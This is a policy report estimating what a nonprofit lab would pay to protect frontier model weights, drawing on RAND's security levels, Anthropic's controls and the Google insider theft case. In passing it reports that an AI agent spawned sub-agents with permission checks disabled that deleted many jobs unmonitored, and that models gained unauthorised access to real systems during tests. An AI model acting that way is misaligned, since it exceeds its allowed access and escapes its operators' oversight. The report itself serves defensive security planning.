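# The Cost of Securing Frontier Model Weights at a Nonprofit Lab

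## Model weights, the thieves to plan for and the five security levels

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its job well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers publish some models' weights for anyone to download, but they keep the weights of most frontier models (those that match or beat the most capable models of their time) private. They do this to protect what they spent on training and because a model good enough at hacking or biology could do great harm in the wrong hands.

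A nonprofit might also hold such a file, either by training a frontier model or by borrowing a copy from a company for safety research. It would have to guard the file against criminals, its own staff and foreign intelligence services. The cost depends mainly on which of these it wants to stop.

### Why the file is worth stealing, and why it is easier to guard than an idea

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who copies the weights avoids these costs. To run the model, they need only computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together. An expert may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

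Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel about protecting research ideas, that someone who steals a model's weights can use the model at once, without doing any research. A company that serves a model over the internet can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but these controls don't apply to a stolen copy. The copy will still have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples, until it stops refusing. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy.

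The size of the weights helps the defender. RAND assumes that frontier weights take up terabytes, which nobody can memorise or dictate over the telephone. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Grunewald and Brass Gershovich contrast weights with ideas. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that an insight as compact as the central idea of the transformer, the design underlying most large language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Ideas are also on laptops, in documents and in people's heads, whereas a lab can keep every copy of its weights on a few servers.

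The size of the weights helps protect them only if something slows the copying. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy (derived). RAND suggests an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and gives 400 kilobytes an hour as one example. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take about 285 years (derived).

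The actual margin is smaller, because a thief can round each weight to four bits with little loss of performance, and part of a model may be dangerous without the rest. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful file is at least ten times smaller than the full one. RAND also describes a looser arrangement, in which each of 50 researchers has a quota of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need more than eight years to copy a useful 100 gigabytes, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months (both figures derived).

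### The thieves

RAND's authors interviewed 32 experts (their conclusion says 31): security and other senior staff at frontier AI companies, government and industry security specialists, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and from published cases they drew up a list of 38 ways to get at weights, in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- stealing or guessing credentials
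- undermining the access-control system
- going round that system, for instance through a forgotten copy
- attacks peculiar to AI, such as distillation, in which the attacker trains a second model on the first one's answers
- reaching data or networks that are hard to reach, including by side channels such as radio emissions
- physical break-in
- tampering with suppliers
- recruiting, planting or coercing people

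Attackers have already used the great majority of these attack methods against real targets, though not necessarily against AI labs. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level for each.

| Class | Who | People and time | Budget for one operation (sourced) | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
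| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; also insiders | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state services, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The strongest states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

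Insiders share a class with crime syndicates because RAND thinks the two take about the same investment to stop. An insider has far less money and skill than a syndicate but makes up for it with legitimate access. At the top of the scale, an intelligence service has already paid for its tools and its network of agents, so one more theft costs it much less than the full budget. RAND also considers OC4 operations routine, since the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred a year.

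The experts roughly scored each class's chances of success with each method against an average technology company with basic defences. For bribing or persuading an employee, they gave OC3 and OC4 four out of five, meaning a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success, and OC5 five. Another method in the same group is what RAND calls organisational leverage, in which an adversary makes investments or grants that look innocent, then uses its hold over the organisation to get access. The experts gave OC5 more than an 80 per cent chance of success with this method, OC4 40 to 60 per cent, and criminals 20 per cent at most. A lab that depends on donations would have to vet its donors as carefully as its staff.

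### What each level adds

The levels are cumulative. SL1 is sensible office practice. The lab encrypts its weights, keeps them mostly with an ordinary cloud provider, logs who opens them, requires a second login factor and installs updates within weeks. One person can be the whole security team. SL2 mostly means doing such things thoroughly. Weights stay on servers, never on laptops, staff log in with physical security keys, an outside firm tests the defences, and somebody qualified is on call day and night. SL2 does not protect against insiders, which RAND names as one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

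SL3 changes how researchers work, because nobody may read the weight file directly. Staff use a narrow software interface, work under an output cap, or go to an isolated room whose computers have no outside connection. RAND suggests limits of 100 people with capped access, 50 with access in the isolated room and 20 who can make copies. Two people must approve every change to sensitive code, the lab rescreens staff with access every six months, and an elite outside team attacks the system using employee credentials and the source code. SL3 would disrupt a safety lab's work more than that of most companies, because RAND notes that popular software for interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, breaks the SL3 rule by giving its users full access to the weights.

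At SL4, RAND's plan no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The lab keeps the weights on a physically separate system under constant guard, and hardware limits the system's total output to perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' file size per year. Staff leave their phones outside. Where the chips support it, the lab uses confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that other software cannot read. RAND suspects that no standard cloud service could meet these requirements. The lab also vets its investors and gives its security team a veto over decisions that might weaken protection.

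SL5 requires a lab to disconnect the weights from outside networks or seal them in tamper-proof devices that can run the model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Armed guards watch the site, nobody accesses the system alone, and senior staff get physical protection. Security must match what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, which officials handle in specially constructed rooms called SCIFs. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A draft SL5 standard has since appeared.

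The demands grow quickly at the higher levels. For example, RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

### Where the experts disagreed

The interviewees largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This disagreement matters more to a budget than an error in any single price. If the first group is right, most of the spending needed to move a lab from SL3 to SL5 is unnecessary. If the second group is right, that spending buys little protection against the strongest states, though it may still stop weaker ones.

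Experts disagreed most strongly about measures that slow people down. Some said weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The dispute matters in practice for a lab of 200 people, because RAND's SL3 limit of 100 would allow half the staff to have access. Experts also disagreed about egress limits, which some considered extremely useful and easy to live with and others considered useless and severely disruptive to legitimate work.

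Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a related split two years later over how to protect ideas. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential. It seems reasonable to trust the intelligence veterans more on what states can do, because many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. But intelligence experience gives them no such advantage in judging what a research lab can tolerate.

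RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly from each security level to the next, but it does not give a price for any of the five. Its closest figure to a budget is the size of the security team, which is at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of headcount, whichever is larger, at SL3 and about 100 people at SL4.

### Why a nonprofit would hold frontier weights

Most outside researchers study a frontier model by sending it questions over the internet, so they can't see its inner workings. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, sometimes requires more access. Interpretability researchers have to see the weights and the activity they produce, and other researchers want to deliberately retrain a model to behave badly and study the results.

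Proposals for institutions to do this work go back several years. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposes government-owned data centres with an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. Outside scientists would study large models' internals on government testbeds, and several billion dollars would pay for training runs with no commercial purpose. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes an international civilian project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. It would secure weights to RAND's fifth level before pooling effort to make models more capable. Brundage also says that AI data centres are currently either big and insecure or small and secure.

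A philanthropic alignment lab already exists on a smaller scale. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution plans small and medium-sized experiments and rules out large training runs. It also expects that much more philanthropic money may arrive through the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's IPO, so a larger nonprofit lab is plausible.

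None of the three estimates the cost of securing model weights. FAI's billions are for training, Brundage sets out a programme of security work without costs, and Resolution does not mention the subject, which is understandable because it plans no large training runs.

### The reference lab and four kinds of cost

There is no published budget to work from, so this report estimates costs for an imaginary nonprofit, the reference lab. It has 200 staff and either a small site, which could run and adjust a borrowed model, or a large one, which could attempt serious training. A rack is a cabinet of AI chips with the equipment that connects them.

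| | Small site | Large site | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 | 200 | Assumed |
| Cost per person per year | $500,000 | $500,000 | Assumed |
| Total staff cost per year | $100 million | $100 million | Derived |
| Racks | 8 | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Price per rack | $4 million | $4 million | Assumed |
| Hardware | $32 million | $4 billion | Derived |

Resolution's whole grant would pay for five small sites or 4 per cent of the large one. Even the large site would be smaller than the leading clusters. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a shared lab among mid-sized economies, projects that the leading computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $10.8 billion in 2027. The large site would cost about 70 per cent as much as the top cluster in 2026 and 37 per cent as much in 2027 (derived). These figures are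 projections from November 2025 and don't reflect what companies went on to build. The large site compares less well by number of chips. It has 72,000, assuming 72 chips to a rack, while IAPS puts frontier clusters at hundreds of thousands.

Abecassis and colleagues also project that the leading training run of 2026 will cost $1.1 billion, about a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. This suggests that stealing a model's weights would cost far less than training the model.

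Protecting either site involves four kinds of cost. Building and equipment costs, such as guarded rooms, shielding and special network hardware, come mostly at the start. Planning ahead lowers these costs. IAPS notes that designing security into a data centre is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features have to be built in from the start.

Annual running costs fall hardest on small organisations. Five per cent of the reference lab's 200 staff is ten people, so RAND's minimum of two dozen security staff applies at SL3, at $12 million a year. The SL4 team of 100 would cost $50 million a year, which would raise the lab's staff bill by half if the team were added to the existing 200. Both figures are derived by assuming that security staff cost the same as other employees. At a company with 5,000 employees, the SL4 team would be 2 per cent of the workforce.

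Researchers get less done for the same pay when they have to wait for approvals, walk to an isolated room or give up their usual software, but this cost doesn't appear on any invoice. Each 1 per cent of lost output costs the reference lab $1 million a year in salaries (derived), not counting the value of the lost research.

Delay is the time before protected work can begin. RAND warns that some SL5 measures may take years, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that building and accrediting isolated facilities to guard ideas at the highest level may take years too. If the whole staff had to wait, each month would cost about $8.3 million in pay (derived). If the lab had already bought the large site's $4 billion worth of chips, they would be ageing in the meantime.

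## Anthropic's defence against criminals and ordinary insiders

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published more than most labs about how it guards its weights. Its main set of protections is called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, and it activated them in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model needed the protections. Half of ASL-3 deals with users who try to get dangerous help from a model, and the other half deals with theft of the weights.

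Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind ASL-3. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, no longer lists the controls that future models will need. It still commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections, so they still describe its current practice. These protections come close to RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, but fall short in at least one important respect.

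### How the controls would stop a theft

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sorts attacks into six kinds: compromised employee devices, tampering with suppliers, physical attacks, attacks on cloud systems, turning limited access into wider access, and copying the data out. Anthropic added more than 100 controls in response and singled out ten of them in its February 2026 Risk Report. The example of a thief who starts with an employee's laptop shows what these ten do.

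Anthropic's staff log in with hardware keys, small devices that respond only to the genuine web address, so a thief who steals a password through a fake login page can't log in with it alone. Company laptops also use allowlisting, which means they run only programs that Anthropic has approved in advance, regardless of how a program arrived. Anthropic claims that allowlisting and its detection software together block less sophisticated malware, but a better-equipped attacker could still get through.

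A thief could instead steal the temporary credential that keeps an employee logged in. But only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights, the cloud rejects sensitive operations from unapproved networks, and privileged users have to log in again every hour. The thief therefore has to work quickly from inside Anthropic's own systems. Barriers between parts of the network slow anyone trying to get from an employee's laptop to the weights.

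Anyone who wants access to the weights must use a physical key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission then expires automatically. For sensitive code, some changes need extra reviews, every change carries a cryptographic signature, and a named team owns each critical part. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes so that engineers lose less time.

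Finally, a thief has to move the copy out of Anthropic's systems. Cloud rules stop anyone writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter, and egress limits slow outbound network traffic. In 2025 Anthropic described these limits as preliminary and experimental, and expected to tighten them over time until it would very probably catch a thief before the copying finished. The right cap depends on how quickly the lab detects a theft. If detection took a week, total unexplained outflow would have to stay below about 165 kilobytes a second to keep a useful 100-gigabyte file from getting out first (derived). A company with millions of customers legitimately sends out far more than that and has to distinguish this traffic from theft. A nonprofit with no customers could operate under a much tighter cap.

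Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these defences work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's 186-page document, Anthropic lists ten controls but redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying the six. The commentary also recounts two incidents relevant to a smaller lab. In one, in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that let them use several models, including the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody accessed any weights.

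In the other case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's AI use or the agents, so it learned of the deletion from the missing jobs and has no record to confirm its belief that the deletion was a mistake. Strict approval for access to the stored weights does little to control unmonitored activity on the surrounding machines.

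### The people the standard leaves out

| Attackers ASL-3 covers | Attackers ASL-3 leaves out |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, with new methods or recruited insiders |
| Terrorist organisations and corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can exploit flaws nobody else knows of |
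| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Any insider working for a state |
| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

In the last row, ASL-3 falls short of SL3, which is meant to stop insiders too. Anthropic claims protection only against employees who cannot request access. Two-party approval would hinder a dishonest researcher who can request it, but Anthropic does not claim that it would be enough to stop one.

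Anthropic widened this exclusion in the same month that it activated the standard. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. It reasoned that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable for a thief who keeps the weights or sells them once, but not for one who posts them online, because a single dishonest employee could then give everyone an unguarded model.

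There may be a second gap. SL3 forbids staff from reading the weight file directly. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in February 2026 the company was considering a pilot in which all work with its models, including research and training, would go through a software interface instead of the raw weights, but it chose other projects. This suggests that some of its researchers still handled raw weights, at least at that point.

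### What it took in staff and time

Anthropic has published no security budget, but it expected ASL-3 to need 5 to 10 per cent of employees in security and related work, and reported 5.2 per cent in May 2025. For the reference lab, 5 to 10 per cent is 10 to 20 people, or $5 million to $10 million a year (derived). RAND's minimum is higher, at two dozen people. At 5.2 per cent, a company reaches two dozen at about 460 employees (derived), so the two sources conflict only for small organisations. RAND's figure seems the safer guide for a lab of 200, since much of the work, such as answering alarms at night, does not shrink with the headcount.

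Beyond the expense of a standing team, security slows a lab's other work. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* argues that this slowdown is a bigger burden than the direct costs, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports this. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how, from early April, the company put hardening its systems ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. The security changes included cutting the number of accounts with standing access to weights and setting computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

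Most teams had met the conditions for going back to their old work by early summer. If each of the 150 engineers cost $500,000 a year, as at the reference lab, two to three months of their time would come to between $12.5 million and $19 million (derived). This estimate excludes the cost of the researchers' time and the delayed products. The work came eleven months after Anthropic had declared its ASL-3 protections active, so a lab should expect to pay for SL3 more than once. A nonprofit has no product teams to borrow, so it would have to take the people from its research.

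Security work can also delay training. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests. It then paused the riskier practice tasks in its training for several weeks while it built a tool to monitor them. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic did not give a cost for the pause. The table below shows what it would cost the reference lab to stop all training for an assumed six weeks.

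| Cost of six weeks' delay | Small site | Large site | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, if all 200 staff had to wait | $11.5 million | $11.5 million | Derived |
| Ageing of idle chips, over a five-year life | $0.7 million | $92 million | Derived; five-year life assumed |

These are upper limits, because most staff and many of the chips would probably be put to other work. But if only a third of the large site stood idle, the loss would be about $31 million, more than double the $12 million a year that RAND's minimum security team would cost. A lab with a large site can save money by finishing its security before the chips arrive. At a small site, nearly all the cost of waiting is staff pay rather than idle chips.

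### What other labs promise and where they stand

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as published in 2025, recommends RAND's level 2 for models that give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for models that could automate it. DeepMind added that its own adoption of these levels might depend on whether other labs did the same. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 does not use RAND's levels, but sets general security requirements for models of "High" capability. OpenAI had not yet written requirements for the next tier, "Critical", and promised to halt development of any such model until it had.

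Anthropic also recommends roughly level 4 across the industry for models that could automate AI research and for those that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons. But its own plan for automated research consists of ambitious security research projects, much closer monitoring of internal work, and published reports on the risks.

Public estimates of labs' security levels are few and mostly old. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from 2024, put most labs at SL2 or SL3. *Security*, a later talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, warned that the leading labs were not on track even to have the option of SL5. The most recent statement is from Anthropic, which wrote in August 2026 that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of attack. Its admission about itself deserves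 more trust than its claim about the others, because a company has little reason to admit its own weakness and some reason to say that its rivals are no better.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, attackers' tools improve along with the models, and each restriction on legitimate use makes stealing the weights more attractive.

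### The dispute over stronger protection

The critics and the companies agree on most of these facts, but the critics complain that nobody plans to do much about them in time. According to the 2024 talk, keeping out the strongest states requires SL5, which might take five years of research and massive investment. A company that made the investment would fall behind its rivals, while most of the benefit would go to the public. The problem is worse because a lab can't easily prove how secure it is without helping attackers, so each company has grounds to suspect the others of cutting corners.

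Anthropic's own timetable partly supports the critics. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October 2026, the company considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete a strong majority of the improvements in its main security programme by July 2027. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It gave no figure for the reduction and had done little work on physical security to match.

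Anthropic answers that it faces a collective-action problem. Its earlier policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies did. It now argues that if careful developers stopped to build stronger protections while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research at the frontier. It still commits to some delays. If it had a clear lead with a model able to automate AI research, it would delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. If its rivals had all made such a case, it would also delay if necessary to match them.

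This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants Anthropic to stop until it reaches SL5. It is a weaker reason not to spend more on security in the meantime, although serious security work did take people away from research in the spring of 2026. A nonprofit could not make the same argument, because a lab that does not sell a model has no market position to lose by waiting. A philanthropic lab that held frontier weights at ASL-3 would be choosing to leave them vulnerable to states.

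### What a nonprofit could buy

A nonprofit that borrowed Claude's weights would probably have to meet at least ASL-3. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including approval by several people for code changes, separation from other systems, protection against insiders, audit logs and regular attack tests.

Many of the controls are settings or services that a cloud customer can rent, but most of them require decisions from somebody at the lab. The split below is an inference from Anthropic's descriptions of the controls, including the plans it published in October 2024.

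| Control | What the lab could buy | What it would have to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | Guarded data centres, from the cloud provider | Its own offices, visitors and laptops |
| Login and device rules | Hardware-key login, short sessions, blocks on unknown devices and networks | Deciding who gets access and removing it when jobs change |
| Two-party approval | Software that holds a request until someone approves it | Approvers who know enough to refuse |
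| Outbound limits | Firewalls and rules on where data may be stored | Setting the caps, handling exceptions, building anything stricter |
| Software control | Allowlisting and scanning tools, from security firms | Approving programs and reviewing code |
| Monitoring | Central logs, automatic alerts, decoys such as fake weights | Investigating alerts, running an insider programme |
| Testing | Outside attack teams | Fixing what they find |

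Approvals would take about two-fifths of one person's working year, or some $200,000 (derived), if staff made 20 requests a day and each took ten minutes of a colleague's time (both assumed). Round-the-clock cover costs much more. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 full-time staff, or five allowing for leave, at $2.5 million a year (derived). An outside firm could watch for alarms for less, but its staff would need access to the lab's logs, and the contractors' case in April 2026 shows how intruders can get in through a supplier.

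A lab that rents from a cloud provider must also trust the provider's staff, some of whom can physically reach the machines while a model is running. Confidential computing would reduce that exposure. Anthropic considered studying whether it could use the technique throughout its research and development, but did not choose that study as one of its first projects.

A lab that owns its machines takes on the security work a cloud provider would otherwise do. Anthropic added goals for data-centre security in October 2026 because it was building more of its own sites and running more machines directly. The reference lab would have to do this work even with eight racks, since a small server room still needs guards, locks, cameras and someone to check every repair technician who comes in.

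## Insiders: the Google theft case and the cost of vetting and watching staff

Guards and locks do little to stop a thief who already works at the lab. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. About three years later he began copying the company's confidential designs for AI computing, and he continued for eleven months.

### What Ding took and how the case ended

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives the prosecution's account. Ding took more than 2,000 pages from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and the verdict concerned these designs rather than model weights.

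Meanwhile, around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China as its chief executive, and he told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer from an altered copy of Google's design. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks. By then, about 19 months had passed since the first upload, and nobody had stopped him from keeping the files. The authorities arrested him in March 2024, initially on four counts of trade secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*).

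In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts but upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The judge found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

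Ding received a prison sentence one day short of a year, two years of supervised release and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

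A lab can't count on the courts to deter thieves like Ding. Each theft count carried up to ten years, yet he got less than one year in total, and the sentence came more than four years after his first upload. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, so a more careful insider would presumably do better.

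### Which controls would have stopped him

A cap on outgoing data would probably not have stopped Ding. At an assumed 100 kilobytes a page, his 2,000 pages come to 200 megabytes, a fifth of the one-gigabyte monthly quota that RAND describes for researchers. Sending them would take only three weeks even under RAND's much tighter example of 400 kilobytes an hour (both derived). If he had been taking weights instead, the monthly quota would have limited him to 11 gigabytes in eleven months, about a ninth of a useful 100-gigabyte file.

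Other controls would have done more. The table is a judgement from the dates and methods in the Justice Department's account.

| Control | Likely effect on Ding | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking uploads to personal accounts | Stops the copying at the first file | Has to tell personal accounts from company ones at the same cloud provider |
| Opening documents only to staff who need them | Reduces what he could take | Leaves him the documents for his own job |
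| Rules on second jobs and foreign contacts | Puts him in breach by about June 2022 | Needs honest reporting, or someone who checks |
| Regular rescreening | Gives the company a chance to find his other job | May come after the copying |
| Two-person approval | Little, because engineers read documents alone all day | Much stronger for weights, which few people need to copy |
| Checks when someone resigns | Might catch the last download | Comes after the uploads |

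Blocking the uploads looks like the best of these, because it doesn't depend on anyone suspecting Ding. A background check at hiring would probably have missed him, because he joined Google three years before the thefts began, and prosecutors connected the start of the thefts to the Chinese company's efforts to recruit him.

The interval between later checks matters too. If Google had screened Ding in May 2022, when the uploads began, a second check six months later would have come in November 2022, about halfway through the copying. RAND recommends this interval at SL3 for staff with access to weights. A second check after 13 months would have come in June 2023, after the uploads had finished.

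### The five-tier staff scheme

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI labs, data-centre operators and government security specialists. The shortest interval in the draft is thirteen months. The standard gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much access the job has to protected models and the systems that guard them.

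| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and baseline checks; every 18 months at SenL-1 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | More intensive than at SenL-2 | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and with references | More intensive again | Also to follow two-person rules and give notice of travel |
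| SenL-5 | Same kinds of interview, every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also to follow special rules for handling weights and accept limits after leaving |

Everybody fills in what the draft calls a "Private SF-86". The SF-86 is the US government's long questionnaire about the past and contacts of people who need a security clearance. The private version relies on records that an ordinary employer may lawfully consult. A promotion to a more sensitive job or a warning sign from monitoring triggers a new check.

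Two people must authorise critical operations on protected models, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues want machines to enforce this, for instance by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. Two authorised people must also be present in the secure rooms, which the draft calls Red Zones. Only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. Anyone else, such as a SenL-4 researcher or a visiting repair technician, must stay with a SenL-5 staff member throughout.

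The escort rule affects researchers too, because every computer with network access to protected information, including their terminals, must be in a Red Zone. A lab therefore can't reserve the top level, SenL-5, for a few custodians and leave its researchers at SenL-3 unless it pays for a great many escorts. Most people who regularly work with the model would need SenL-5.

The draft builds on a catalogue of controls from NIST, the US standards agency. One of these controls is an insider-threat team drawn from several departments. NIST notes that lasting resentment, conflicts with colleagues and other trouble at work often come before some types of insider crime. Personnel records can therefore help the team decide whom to look at, but using them raises privacy problems, and NIST wants lawyers involved. At SL5, the team can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear.

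### Whether private vetting is enough

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. They leave open whether it is strong enough for SL5 or whether labs need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new law.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, apparently a later draft of the same rule, offers labs two ways to screen staff. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to clear. The Task Force thinks this gives the strongest assurance, but it requires a willing government and perhaps new legal authority. The other is the SenL scheme, which a lab can run by itself, though the Task Force says information from the government would greatly improve it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5 and also includes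 personnel security among the problems to solve.

The lack of government help with vetting probably matters more for agents planted by an intelligence service than for employees who turn later. A planted agent may arrive with a prepared life story, and the government may know things about that person that no employer could find. Someone like Ding, who becomes a thief years after joining, would be hard for either the government or an employer to spot at hiring. To guard against that kind of insider, a lab would do better to spend on upload controls, monitoring and two-person rules.

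Private vetting therefore seems adequate for a nonprofit that aims at SL3, where the main danger is criminals and dishonest employees acting for themselves. It looks too weak to rely on heavily at SL5. RAND's experts rated the strongest states' chances of recruiting an employee highly, so a lab at that level should assume vetting will sometimes fail.

### What changes at a small nonprofit

Two-person rules are hard to follow when few people qualify. Suppose each SenL-5 employee is away on 15 per cent of working days, independently of the others (assumed). With only two such employees, at least one would be away on 28 per cent of days, so the secure room would stay shut for about 69 days of a 250-day working year. With four, it would stay shut for about three days, and with five, for less than one (all derived).

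So five people are enough to keep the room open in office hours. Keeping two people there day and night would take ten people, at $5 million a year (derived). If the two-person rule applies only while the room is occupied, a lab could avoid most of that cost by locking the room at night and letting long computing jobs run with nobody inside. Researchers could no longer come in alone on a Sunday, and some would mind.

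A small staff also makes collusion easier. NIST suggests rotating the pairs so that a dishonest employee can't choose who approves a request. But five people form only ten pairs. If the lab drew one pair at random each working day, two colluding employees would be on duty together about 25 times a year. Twenty people form 190 pairs, so the same two would be on duty together only once or twice a year (derived). Rotation still helps a small lab, but much less than it helps a large one, so the cap on outgoing data matters more.

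US security clearances ordinarily go only to citizens, so requiring them could exclude much of an international research staff. Private vetting is more open to foreign researchers, but a ten-year background check is harder when someone spent most of that time abroad. SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists as unresolved how to screen people from other countries to an equivalent standard.

Governments can also cut off foreign staff's access to models at short notice. In June 2026, US export controls barred the release of two Anthropic models to foreign persons, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and kept its own foreign employees out of the models, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after its letter of 12 June. If half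 of the reference lab's staff were foreign nationals (assumed) and had no other work for 18 days, their pay for that period would be about $2.5 million (derived). Most would find other work, but a project that relied on one model from another developer could stall.

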